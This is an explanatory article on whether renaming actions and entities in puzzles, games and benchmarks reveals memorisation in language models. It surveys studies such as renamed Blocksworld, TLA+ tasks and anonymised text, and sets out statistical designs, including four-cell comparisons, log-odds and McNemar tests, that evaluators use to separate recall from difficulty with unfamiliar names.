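A lower score after renaming means that the original score depended on memorisation only if the drop comes from lost recall. Names seem to prompt recall. *ShadowBench* (2026) tested models on questions about well-known entities with and without their names, and a Qwen model's accuracy on one group of technology questions fell from 74.45% to 62.0% without them. The paper calls the name a "mandatory trigger" for accurate recall, which is too strong because the model still answered most of the questions correctly without it.

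### Renaming Blocksworld a little at a time

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, on the same 40 Blocksworld puzzles at five levels of renaming. Each level replaced a larger share of the action and relation names with meaningless labels.

| Names replaced | Puzzles solved | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
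|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 of 40 | 67.5% | 52.0% to 79.9% |
| 25% | 25 of 40 | 62.5% | 47.0% to 75.8% |
| 50% | 19 of 40 | 47.5% | 32.9% to 62.5% |
| 75% | 15 of 40 | 37.5% | 24.2% to 53.0% |
| 100% | 16 of 40 | 40.0% | 26.3% to 55.4% |

The researchers measured a puzzle's difficulty by the length of its shortest solution, which they found with a program that tries every one-step plan, then every two-step plan, and so on. Renaming leaves each action's conditions and effects unchanged, so every plan still works when translated into the new names, and the shortest one is the same length.

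The rise at the end of the table is a single puzzle, too few to interpret. The overall loss of 11 puzzles is larger than chance would usually produce, so the vocabulary did affect the model's success. Qwen attempted every puzzle at every level, and its failures came from badly formed or illegal actions.

Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how easily the model could interpret the names. But Qwen had very probably read about Blocksworld in training. Names such as "pick-up" and "stack" could have helped it understand the actions, recall familiar plans, or both. Because replacing the names removes both kinds of help at once, the experiment shows that vocabulary affected performance, but not which loss caused the drop.

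The output limit may also have contributed to the lower score. Qwen had 2,048 tokens for its reasoning and plan at every level, but models usually write more when solving renamed puzzles. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that a smaller model from the same family, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, averaged 353 tokens on ordinary Blocksworld and 1,479 with misleading names. For GPT-4.1, the averages were 556 and 3,837. The same limit can therefore cut off more plans on renamed puzzles, and the marking program would count an unfinished plan as a failure.

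A separate test in the same paper illustrates why evaluators should compare results on the same puzzles before and after renaming, not on two different collections. When the two sets were generated independently, Qwen solved 30% of the ordinary puzzles and 35% of the fully renamed ones. From those figures alone, renaming would appear to do no harm.

### Renaming tasks the model has not seen

An evaluator can estimate how much new names alone lower a score by renaming something that the model cannot have memorised, such as a newly written game. Any drop there must have a cause other than memorisation. It is hard to be sure what a commercial model's training data contained, so Bisharat and colleagues trained their own models.

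The researchers used TLA+, a language engineers use to describe how a system may behave. In each of their 111 tasks, a model reads an English description of a system and writes it in TLA+. They trained two copies of a model on 292 other tasks, plus a different half of the 111 for each copy, so each test task was familiar to one copy and new to the other. They repeated this with a second model, then tested the copies with the original names and with random strings in their place.

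If c is the success rate with the original names and r is the rate with the new ones, the extra loss on familiar tasks is

(c − r) on seen tasks − (c − r) on unseen tasks.

The table gives the results in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Loss on unseen tasks | Extra loss on seen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 4.9 (2.0 to 8.4) | 3.3 (−0.2 to 7.3) |
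| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3 (−2.0 to 4.9) | 3.6 (−0.9 to 8.2) |

Qwen lost about 8.2 points on tasks it had seen, but it also lost 4.9 points on tasks it had never seen, so memorisation need not explain all of the loss on the seen tasks. The intervals are too wide to show exactly how much of that loss came from memorisation, and Gemma's loss on unseen tasks could be zero.

Memory showed more clearly in the probability the models assigned to a task's original human-written solution. Training on the task raised that probability, and renaming removed about half of the increase. The unseen tasks are also somewhat familiar, because both copies learned the usual naming habits of TLA+ authors from the 292 shared tasks.

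A shortage of tokens was not the main cause of Qwen's loss. Random strings take more tokens, and these models had a limit of only 1,024, but in the 43 tasks where no answer reached that limit, Qwen still lost 9.8 points on unseen tasks.

### Drops caused by the marking

The same study shows how marking can cause most of a drop in the score. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 28.3% of attempts with the original names and 18.2% with random strings. But the usual marking program looks up parts of the answer by name, and in 78 of the 111 tasks the description omits at least one name that the program requires.

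With the original names, a model can sometimes guess a conventional name such as "TypeOK". After renaming, the program might look for "Octvcq", which no model could guess. Claude's success on those 78 tasks fell from 11.3% to zero.

Bisharat and colleagues then marked the same answers by comparing how the systems behaved, whatever their parts were called. On the 90 tasks where this was possible, Claude's success rate was 38.4% with the original names and 35.3% with random ones, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5's was 10.9% with both. An evaluator who asks models to program a renamed game could make the same mistake by testing for function names that the instructions never mention.

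### Restoring the meaning

Another check is to give the model a map from the new names to the original ones. If its score recovers, the model had trouble with the new names. If its score does not recover, as with GPT-4 on renamed Blocksworld, the model may be unable to plan while translating. Neither result shows whether the model relied on memorised plans, because turning "attack" back into "pick up" restores the word's meaning and also makes those plans easier to recall.

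Synonyms might better separate reliance on meaning from memorisation. An evaluator could replace "pick up" with "lift" and "stack" with "place on top", changing the wording but keeping the meaning. A model that does well with synonyms and badly with random strings probably relies more on meaning than on remembered text, although it may still recognise the puzzle. Bisharat and colleagues found that Claude did about as well with meaningful replacements as with random strings, but they used the marking program that requires unstated names, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether meaning helps.

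Kharlapenko and colleagues studied QwQ-32B's internal representations as it worked on renamed Blocksworld puzzles. Its representations of the same action under different names grew more alike, until the similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. When the researchers inserted representations from late in the process near the start of new attempts, the model's accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%.

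The model evidently has to do some work to interpret the names, and it does better when part of that work is already done. But the later representations also resemble those for ordinary Blocksworld, so they might help the model recall familiar methods as well as understand the actions.

### Anonymised text outside games

Organisations often remove names from text to protect privacy before giving it to a model. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects the performance of five models from 2024 on eleven benchmarks. A separate program replaced each name with a category and a number, so that London might become "LOC-1" throughout a text, and restored the names in the answers before they were marked.

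The table shows scores before and after anonymisation on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Teuken-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB (answering from supplied documents) | 0.80 → 0.32 | 0.53 → 0.31 | 0.69 → 0.34 | 0.63 → 0.39 | 0.82 → 0.38 |
| MMLU-PRO (academic and professional questions) | 0.63 → 0.55 | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.47 → 0.42 | 0.55 → 0.49 | 0.71 → 0.61 |
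| MedQA (medical questions) | 0.88 → 0.83 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.91 → 0.88 | 0.94 → 0.87 | 0.87 → 0.83 |
| MUSR (multi-step reasoning) | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.52 → 0.54 | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.62 → 0.59 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.45 → 0.51 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.67 → 0.68 | 0.69 → 0.74 |

Averaged over all eleven benchmarks, the drop in score ranged from 2.3 points for Teuken-7B to 6.9 for Qwen2.5-72B. The RGB benchmark accounts for more than half of every model's drop. The researchers suggest that stronger models lose more because they rely more on names, but weak models also start with lower scores, which have less room to fall. Teuken-7B, for example, scored zero on one benchmark with or without names.

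Many of these losses occurred because the anonymising program removed information that the questions needed, not because answers had been memorised. One question gave two exchange rates, $1.36 and $1.40, and asked whether the euro had risen. Anonymisation replaced the amounts with numbered labels, so nobody could tell which was larger. Renaming a game should not remove such information, since the game's rules define everything a player needs.

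MUSR is closer to a renamed game. Names appear about 67 times on average in its texts, but no model's score changed by more than three points, presumably because the texts supply most of the facts needed. With GPT-4o mini, the researchers also tried labels that did not distinguish one person or place from another. Its MUSR score was 0.70 with numbered labels, 0.58 with category-only labels, and 0.52 with a single marker for everything. The extra loss came from giving different things the same name, which a faulty name map would also do.

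Telling GPT-4o mini that the text had been anonymised made no consistent difference. Such a warning is much less helpful than a name map because it doesn't reveal what any label stands for.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of missing information. They replaced the people, places, dates and numbers in the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles with invented ones, then asked matching questions about both versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the details, all nine models they tested scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on the invented versions.

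Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers about the invented documents matched real facts. Such matches should have been common if the models had simply been recalling those facts, so familiar details seem to have helped mainly in some other way, perhaps by making the text easier to follow.

Evaluators could examine wrong moves to tell whether a model is recalling the original game or losing track of the new names. Huang and colleagues found that a model answered renamed puzzles with ordinary Blocksworld actions, which is a clear sign of recall. Confusing two new labels would instead point to trouble with tracking. In the gradual-renaming experiment, using an action's old name counted as an ordinary failure, so the published scores can't be used to tell these two errors apart.

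Tighidet and colleagues also tested whether more reasoning would close the gap between the real and invented versions. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at both medium and high effort. More reasoning did not remove the advantage of familiar text here, although it can help when a model is running out of tokens.

### How people cope with strange names

Testing people can show how much a disguise lowers scores when memory of the task plays no part. The early Blocksworld studies tested people only on the ordinary version, but there are human results for other disguised puzzles.

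*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles from a linguistics competition for school students, who work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. The researchers swapped letters in ways that preserved the patterns needed for the solution. In Turkish, for example, some endings depend on pairs of vowels, so they kept those pairs together. Two medallists from the international competition checked a sample of the altered puzzles and confirmed that the same steps still solved them.

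The researchers then randomly gave 172 people the original or disguised version of one of six fairly easy puzzles. People scored 5.7 points lower on the disguised versions. On the same puzzles, the models lost 8.6 points on average, and the reasoning models lost 5.8. A drop of about six points is therefore not enough to show that a reasoning model had memorised these puzzles.

Similar drops can have different causes. With the information needed to solve the puzzles removed, GPT-4o answered 8% of the original questions correctly and 2% of the disguised ones. In some cases it could translate the language without that information, including a sentence into Welsh. Models' scores also fell by a comparable amount on five puzzles that the competition had not yet published online. The models could not have memorised those answers, but they may have known something of the languages.

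*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) found larger effects in a platform game with ladders, spikes, a key and a door. Only the pictures differed between versions, so the layout and the shortest route stayed the same, and a different group of 120 people played each version. Players took an average of 1.8 minutes with the normal pictures, 4.3 minutes when plain coloured blocks replaced the objects, and 6.1 minutes when the pictures were misleading, with ice cream in place of spikes and fire in place of ladders.

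None of these players had seen the game before, so they must have been using general knowledge, such as that keys open doors, rather than memory of the game. In a simpler game, people took about twice as long with unfamiliar pictures as with familiar ones, while a learning program without such knowledge needed about four million actions with either set. However, these players received no instructions, so pictures mattered more to them than names should to a model that has the full rules.

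A test of people on renamed games would need to record time as well as accuracy, since renaming may slow them down even when they reach the right answer. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) used a design that would also suit games. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, they asked people to predict the output of programs, some of which had renamed or misleading identifiers, and recorded both time and accuracy.

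### When the score stays the same

A steady score after renaming does not necessarily show generalisation either, because a model may recognise the game and still use what it remembers. Many models could have done this with disguised tic-tac-toe.

In *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks* (2025), researchers added noise to programming and mathematics problems, or deleted text from them, until people could not read them and key instructions were missing. All the models tested could still solve some of these problems. The researchers did not see this with problems published after the models' training data ended, which strongly suggests that the models had memorised the older ones.

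Renaming leaves all the rules in place, so success on a renamed game does not suggest memorisation in the same way. An evaluator could adapt the idea by omitting an essential rule that would be hard to guess. A model that follows the missing rule anyway has probably recognised the game.

### Whether a model should need meaningful names

Researchers disagree about whether doing worse without meaningful names is a fault in a model. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam and colleagues argue that a model that really reasons should do as well after the names are changed. The written rules state exactly what each action does. A model that relies on the ordinary meaning of "pick up" is using information from outside the rules, and may fail when someone describes a new problem in unusual terms.

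Names are rarely arbitrary in ordinary use. Programmers choose them to explain what their code does, and Bisharat and colleagues cite research showing that people understand formal descriptions better when the names are meaningful. It is therefore sensible for a reader to use names as evidence. Removing them tests a model under conditions it will seldom meet, and the research on people shows that a capable reasoner can find those conditions harder.

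The human results are evidence against the strict claim that names should not affect reasoning, but they do not explain every drop in a model's score. GPT-4 failed almost completely on Blocksworld with misleading names, a far worse result than the modest loss people showed on the linguistics puzzles. The tasks were different, but a drop that large means GPT-4 could hardly use the written rules without familiar words, whether or not it had memorised any plans.

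How serious a fault this is depends on what the model is for. Its score on random strings may matter little to someone who wants help with well-written code, but should matter a great deal to someone who needs a model to follow unfamiliar rules exactly, especially if the names mislead. If the rules state that "attack" means lifting a block, a model that treats it as fighting is mistaken, even if that is the word's usual meaning.

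## Designing the comparison and testing the difference

A lower score on a renamed game can reflect lost recall, the trouble of working with strange names, or both. To estimate the trouble on its own, an evaluator can also rename a game that the model has probably never read about. The full comparison needs four scores, for a familiar game and an obscure one, each with its original names and with new ones. In this invented example, one model plays both games:

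| Game | Original names | New names | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Obscure | 60% | 48% | 12 points |

The drop on the obscure game estimates what renaming costs a model that has nothing to recall. Any further drop on the familiar game estimates the part due to recall:

extra drop = (drop on the familiar game) − (drop on the obscure game).

In the example, this is 10 − 12 = −2 points, which suggests that recall contributed nothing. A different measure of the drops reverses that result (see the section on log-odds below).

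Bisharat and colleagues used the same subtraction in their TLA+ experiments, but they had trained the models themselves and knew which tasks were in each one's training data. With a commercial model, an evaluator has to rely on the game's obscurity instead. Boardwalk used half of this design, testing familiar and obscure games only under new names.

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) applied the four-cell logic to school mathematics. They gave five open models 200 published problems in the original wording and in two new wordings, then did the same with 60 unpublished problems of their own, which corresponded to the obscure game. No model showed a convincing advantage on the published wording, but the 60 private problems gave such an imprecise estimate of how much rewording lowered performance that the researchers recommend using at least as many private problems as published ones.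 By the same reasoning, an obscure game needs at least as many test problems as the familiar one.

### What the subtraction assumes

The subtraction works only if, apart from its effect on recall, renaming lowers performance equally on both games. A model has more chances to mix up names in a game with 60 new names than in one with 15, and losing a helpful name like "capture" may lower performance more than losing one that explained little. An evaluator can reduce this imbalance by choosing games with similar numbers of names and using the same kind of replacement for both.

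Rewording a test can lower scores substantially, even for models that were not trained on its questions. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared published test questions with reworded versions. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely ending to a passage, uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded questions. Models that researchers had deliberately contaminated dropped by the same amount.

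Opoku and Banahene handle the uncertainty by setting a limit, ρ, on how many points apart the two drops unrelated to recall could be. If the interval for the extra drop runs from L to U, the widened interval runs from L − ρ to U + ρ. For example, if the extra drop is 15 points with an interval from 5 to 25, the widened interval runs from 0 to 30 when ρ is 5. The result is then evidence of recall only if the evaluator can argue that the drops unrelated to recall differ by less than five points. In Opoku and Banahene's simulations, where those drops differed by five points, 95% intervals that ignored the difference contained the true value only 44.5% of the time.

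The obscure game must be one the model has read little about. Otherwise, renaming it also blocks some recall, and the extra drop for the well-known game comes out too small. Someone who controls the training could avoid guessing what the model has read by choosing at random which of several new games to describe in the training data, but other testers can't do this. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) makes the general case for such randomisation.

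Even if all of this holds, the extra drop measures only the recall that renaming prevents. Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four models on 100 published problems. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the wording used in training and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen, so comparing the two wordings would have detected only about 6 of the 25 points. A model that recognises a renamed game can likewise use its memory in both versions. An extra drop near zero is therefore weak evidence that the model does not rely on memory.

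### Percentage points or log-odds

In the invented example, the success rate fell by more percentage points on the obscure game. But failures on the familiar game tripled, from 5% to 15%, while failures on the obscure game rose by less than a third, from 40% to 52%. Log-odds take account of these proportional changes. If p is the success rate, the odds of success are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

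| Game | Odds | Log-odds | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 19 → 5.67 | 2.94 → 1.73 | 1.21 |
| Obscure | 1.50 → 0.92 | 0.41 → −0.08 | 0.49 |

On the log-odds scale, the score on the familiar game fell more than twice as much. The two scales give different results because a percentage point near 100% corresponds to a larger change in log-odds than one near 50%. A drop of 0.49 in log-odds takes a model from 60% to 48%, but from 95% only to 92%. The score on the familiar game fell further, to 85%.

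The better scale depends on how new names cause failures. Xiao and Cheng use the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, in which the log-odds of a correct answer equal the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. If strange names make every problem harder by the same amount, both games should lose roughly the same log-odds, and the example suggests recall. But strange names might instead spoil a fixed share of otherwise correct answers, for instance if the model miscopies a string. On that assumption the example shows no sign of recall, because the obscure game lost a fifth of its successes and the familiar game only about a tenth.

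Log-odds also magnify chance differences near 100%. If the model had solved 97 of 100 familiar problems under the original names instead of 95, its log-odds would have been 0.53 higher, which is more than the obscure game's drop. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so an evaluator cannot calculate a drop for a model that never fails. For small tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends a Bayesian method that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. After S successes in N attempts, the plausible rates follow the distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S), which still allows for a rate below 100% after a perfect score.

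An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by choosing tasks on which the model, given the original names, scores about the same in both games and well below 100%. The game whose score falls further when the names are changed then has the larger drop on every scale. If this isn't possible, the evaluator should choose one scale before seeing the results and report the drops on both scales. If the scales disagree, as they do here, the scores alone cannot support a claim about recall.

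### Matching games on difficulty

A model can score the same on two games that differ in difficulty. If memory helps with the familiar game, the scores will be equal only if that game is harder, and renaming may lower scores more on a harder game. Evaluators therefore also need measures of difficulty that don't depend on the model's score.

If a game has formal rules, researchers can count them and measure their depth, meaning how many layers of other rules each rule relies on. Świechowski and colleagues compared 40 features of their games with the models' strict scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best predictor of a low score was the maximum depth of the rules that determine the next position, with a correlation of −0.53. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was the number of those rules, with a correlation of −0.60. A correlation of −0.53 accounts for only about 28% of the variation between games, so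 two games with equally deep rules may still differ greatly in difficulty. Because the best predictor differed between the models, a pair of games that is well matched for one model may also be badly matched for another.

The length of a puzzle's shortest solution is a natural measure of its difficulty, but finding it can take a long search. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* tested a quicker estimate that ignores how one action can undo another. Across three kinds of puzzle, the estimate's correlation with the true shortest length averaged 0.93, compared with 0.66 for a count of objects.

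A puzzle with a short solution can still be hard for a language model. In one of the paper's tests, Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30% of the Blocksworld puzzles but none of the Logistics puzzles, which involve delivering packages. Among the puzzles that the researchers' search program could solve, the median shortest solution was four steps in Blocksworld and five in Logistics.

Another option is a solver's effort, such as the number of positions a program examines before finding the answer. This includes dead ends, which the length of the solution leaves out, but it still measures a conventional program's work. Human judgement may be no better a guide. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, used the results of 22 models to estimate the difficulty of a set of science questions. The estimates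 were only weakly related to the question writers' own difficulty labels.

Each measure misses something, so it is safer to match games on several measures and to test each game at several sizes. An evaluator who uses trial scores to select problems should then run the original versions again, because some problems will look easy only because the model was lucky, and its score on them will tend to fall the next time whether or not the names change. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared versions of two models. Scores mostly fell on questions where they had been high and mostly rose on questions where they had been low.

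### Testing the same problems under both names

An evaluator who gives a model the same problems under both sets of names can compare the results problem by problem, which uses more of the data than comparing totals. In the gradual-renaming experiment, Qwen solved 27 of 40 puzzles with the original names and 16 with every name replaced, but these totals don't show how many puzzles it solved only with the new names.

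Let b be the number of puzzles that the model solved only with the original names, and c the number that it solved only with the new ones. The exact McNemar test uses only these b + c puzzles, because the others had the same result both times. If the names made no difference, each of these puzzles would be equally likely to count towards b or c. The p-value is the probability that b + c tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as the puzzles did.

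The totals fix b − c at 11, but b and c could take many values:

| Solved only with original names (b) | Solved only with new names (c) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 14 | 3 | 0.013 |
| 18 | 7 | 0.043 |
| 24 | 13 | 0.10 |

The difference is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 if c is seven or less. The last row shows the most extreme case possible: Qwen solved every puzzle at least once but only three of them both times. This is unlikely because some puzzles are usually too hard under any names.

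Some answers normally change in both directions, even when the problems are identical. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the same 18 flawed problems twice. The model rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but its verdict changed on seven of the 18.

Researchers can remove this uncertainty by publishing the result for every problem. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) provides these results for all 19 models tested, so anyone can recompute its figures.

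### Testing the extra drop

McNemar's test can show that renaming lowered the score on one game. A claim about recall also requires evidence that the familiar game's drop was larger than the obscure game's. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the difference on each problem. For a renamed game, this is 1 if the model solved the problem only with the original names, −1 if it solved it only with the new ones, and 0 otherwise. If these differences have variance V₁ in the familiar game and V₂ in the obscure one, with n problems in each, then

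standard error of the extra drop = √((V₁ + V₂) / n).

Suppose the invented example had 100 problems per game, with b = 12 and c = 2 in the familiar game and b = 20 and c = 8 in the obscure one. The standard error is about 6.3 points, so the 95% interval for the extra drop of −2 points runs from about −14 to 10. In log-odds, the extra drop is 0.72, with an interval from roughly −0.3 to 1.7. Both intervals include zero, so the data are consistent with no extra drop on either scale.

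According to Miller's sample-size formula, the evaluator would need to expand the test to about 310 problems per game, each in both versions, to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra drop of 10 points. Detecting an extra drop of 5 points with the same probability would take about 1,240 problems per game.

These intervals allow for a different choice of problems from the same two games, but not for a different choice of games. Keller and colleagues similarly distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. To support a claim about familiar games in general, a study needs several games of each kind and an analysis that treats the games, like the problems, as a sample.

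Problems from one game tend to be easy or hard together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated problems. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error three times as large. Mixed models, which treat both games and problems as random samples, can account for this. Keller and colleagues describe one such model, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the approach to many language models at once. A study that compares many language models and disguises also needs a stricter threshold for significance.

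With only a few games, the usual formulas give confidence intervals that are too narrow. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the intervals were too narrow even after Miller's correction for related questions. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups of related questions was reliable at every sample size.

A simpler check is to match each familiar game with an obscure one and count the pairs in which the score fell further on the familiar game. If recall made no difference, the larger fall would be equally likely on either game. Five pairs all going the same way would give a two-sided p-value of 0.06, and six would give 0.03. A study with fewer than six pairs cannot reach the 0.05 threshold with this check, however many problems it includes.

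Each game also needs several name maps, since a model's score can vary widely between them. But 40 puzzles under five maps are not equivalent to 200 separate puzzles. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which used paraphrased questions, estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole questions, keeping all the paraphrases of a question together. An evaluator can do the same with a puzzle and its renamed versions, and should also resample the maps if the conclusion is meant to cover other names.

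### Recognition and reasoning tokens

A small extra drop is more informative if the model did not recognise the familiar game. Evaluators should therefore report results separately for recognised and unrecognised cases, and compare each group with the same problems under the original names. Otherwise, a model that recognises the game mainly on easy problems will seem to benefit from recognition. The unrecognised group will still include some cases where the model recognised the game but its reasoning trace did not show it, since Rada and Lisý could establish only lower bounds on recognition from these traces.

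A comparison should report reasoning tokens alongside scores, because a model may keep its score only by reasoning for much longer. It should also report the share of answers that reached the token limit, because a tight limit can lower scores a great deal. When Opoku and Banahene allowed Qwen2.5-7B only 320 tokens, it reached the limit on 29.8% of the mathematics problems and scored 71.0% on the published wording. With 768 tokens and a more lenient marking program, it never reached the limit and scored 93.0%.

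### A checklist

These questions apply both to planning a test and to reading someone else's:

- Does the test include familiar and obscure games, each with original and new names?
- What evidence is there that the model knows little about the obscure games?
- Do the games have similar numbers of names and rules, and do they take a solver similar effort?
- Do the original scores leave room to fall, and do percentage points and log-odds lead to the same conclusion?
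- Did the model attempt the same problems under both sets of names, and did the researchers publish every result?
- Did each game have several name maps?
- Is there an interval for the extra drop itself, and does it treat games as samples if the claim is about games in general?
- How often did the model recognise the familiar games, and how did it do when it apparently didn't?
- How many reasoning tokens did it use in each of the four conditions, and how many answers were cut off or unreadable?
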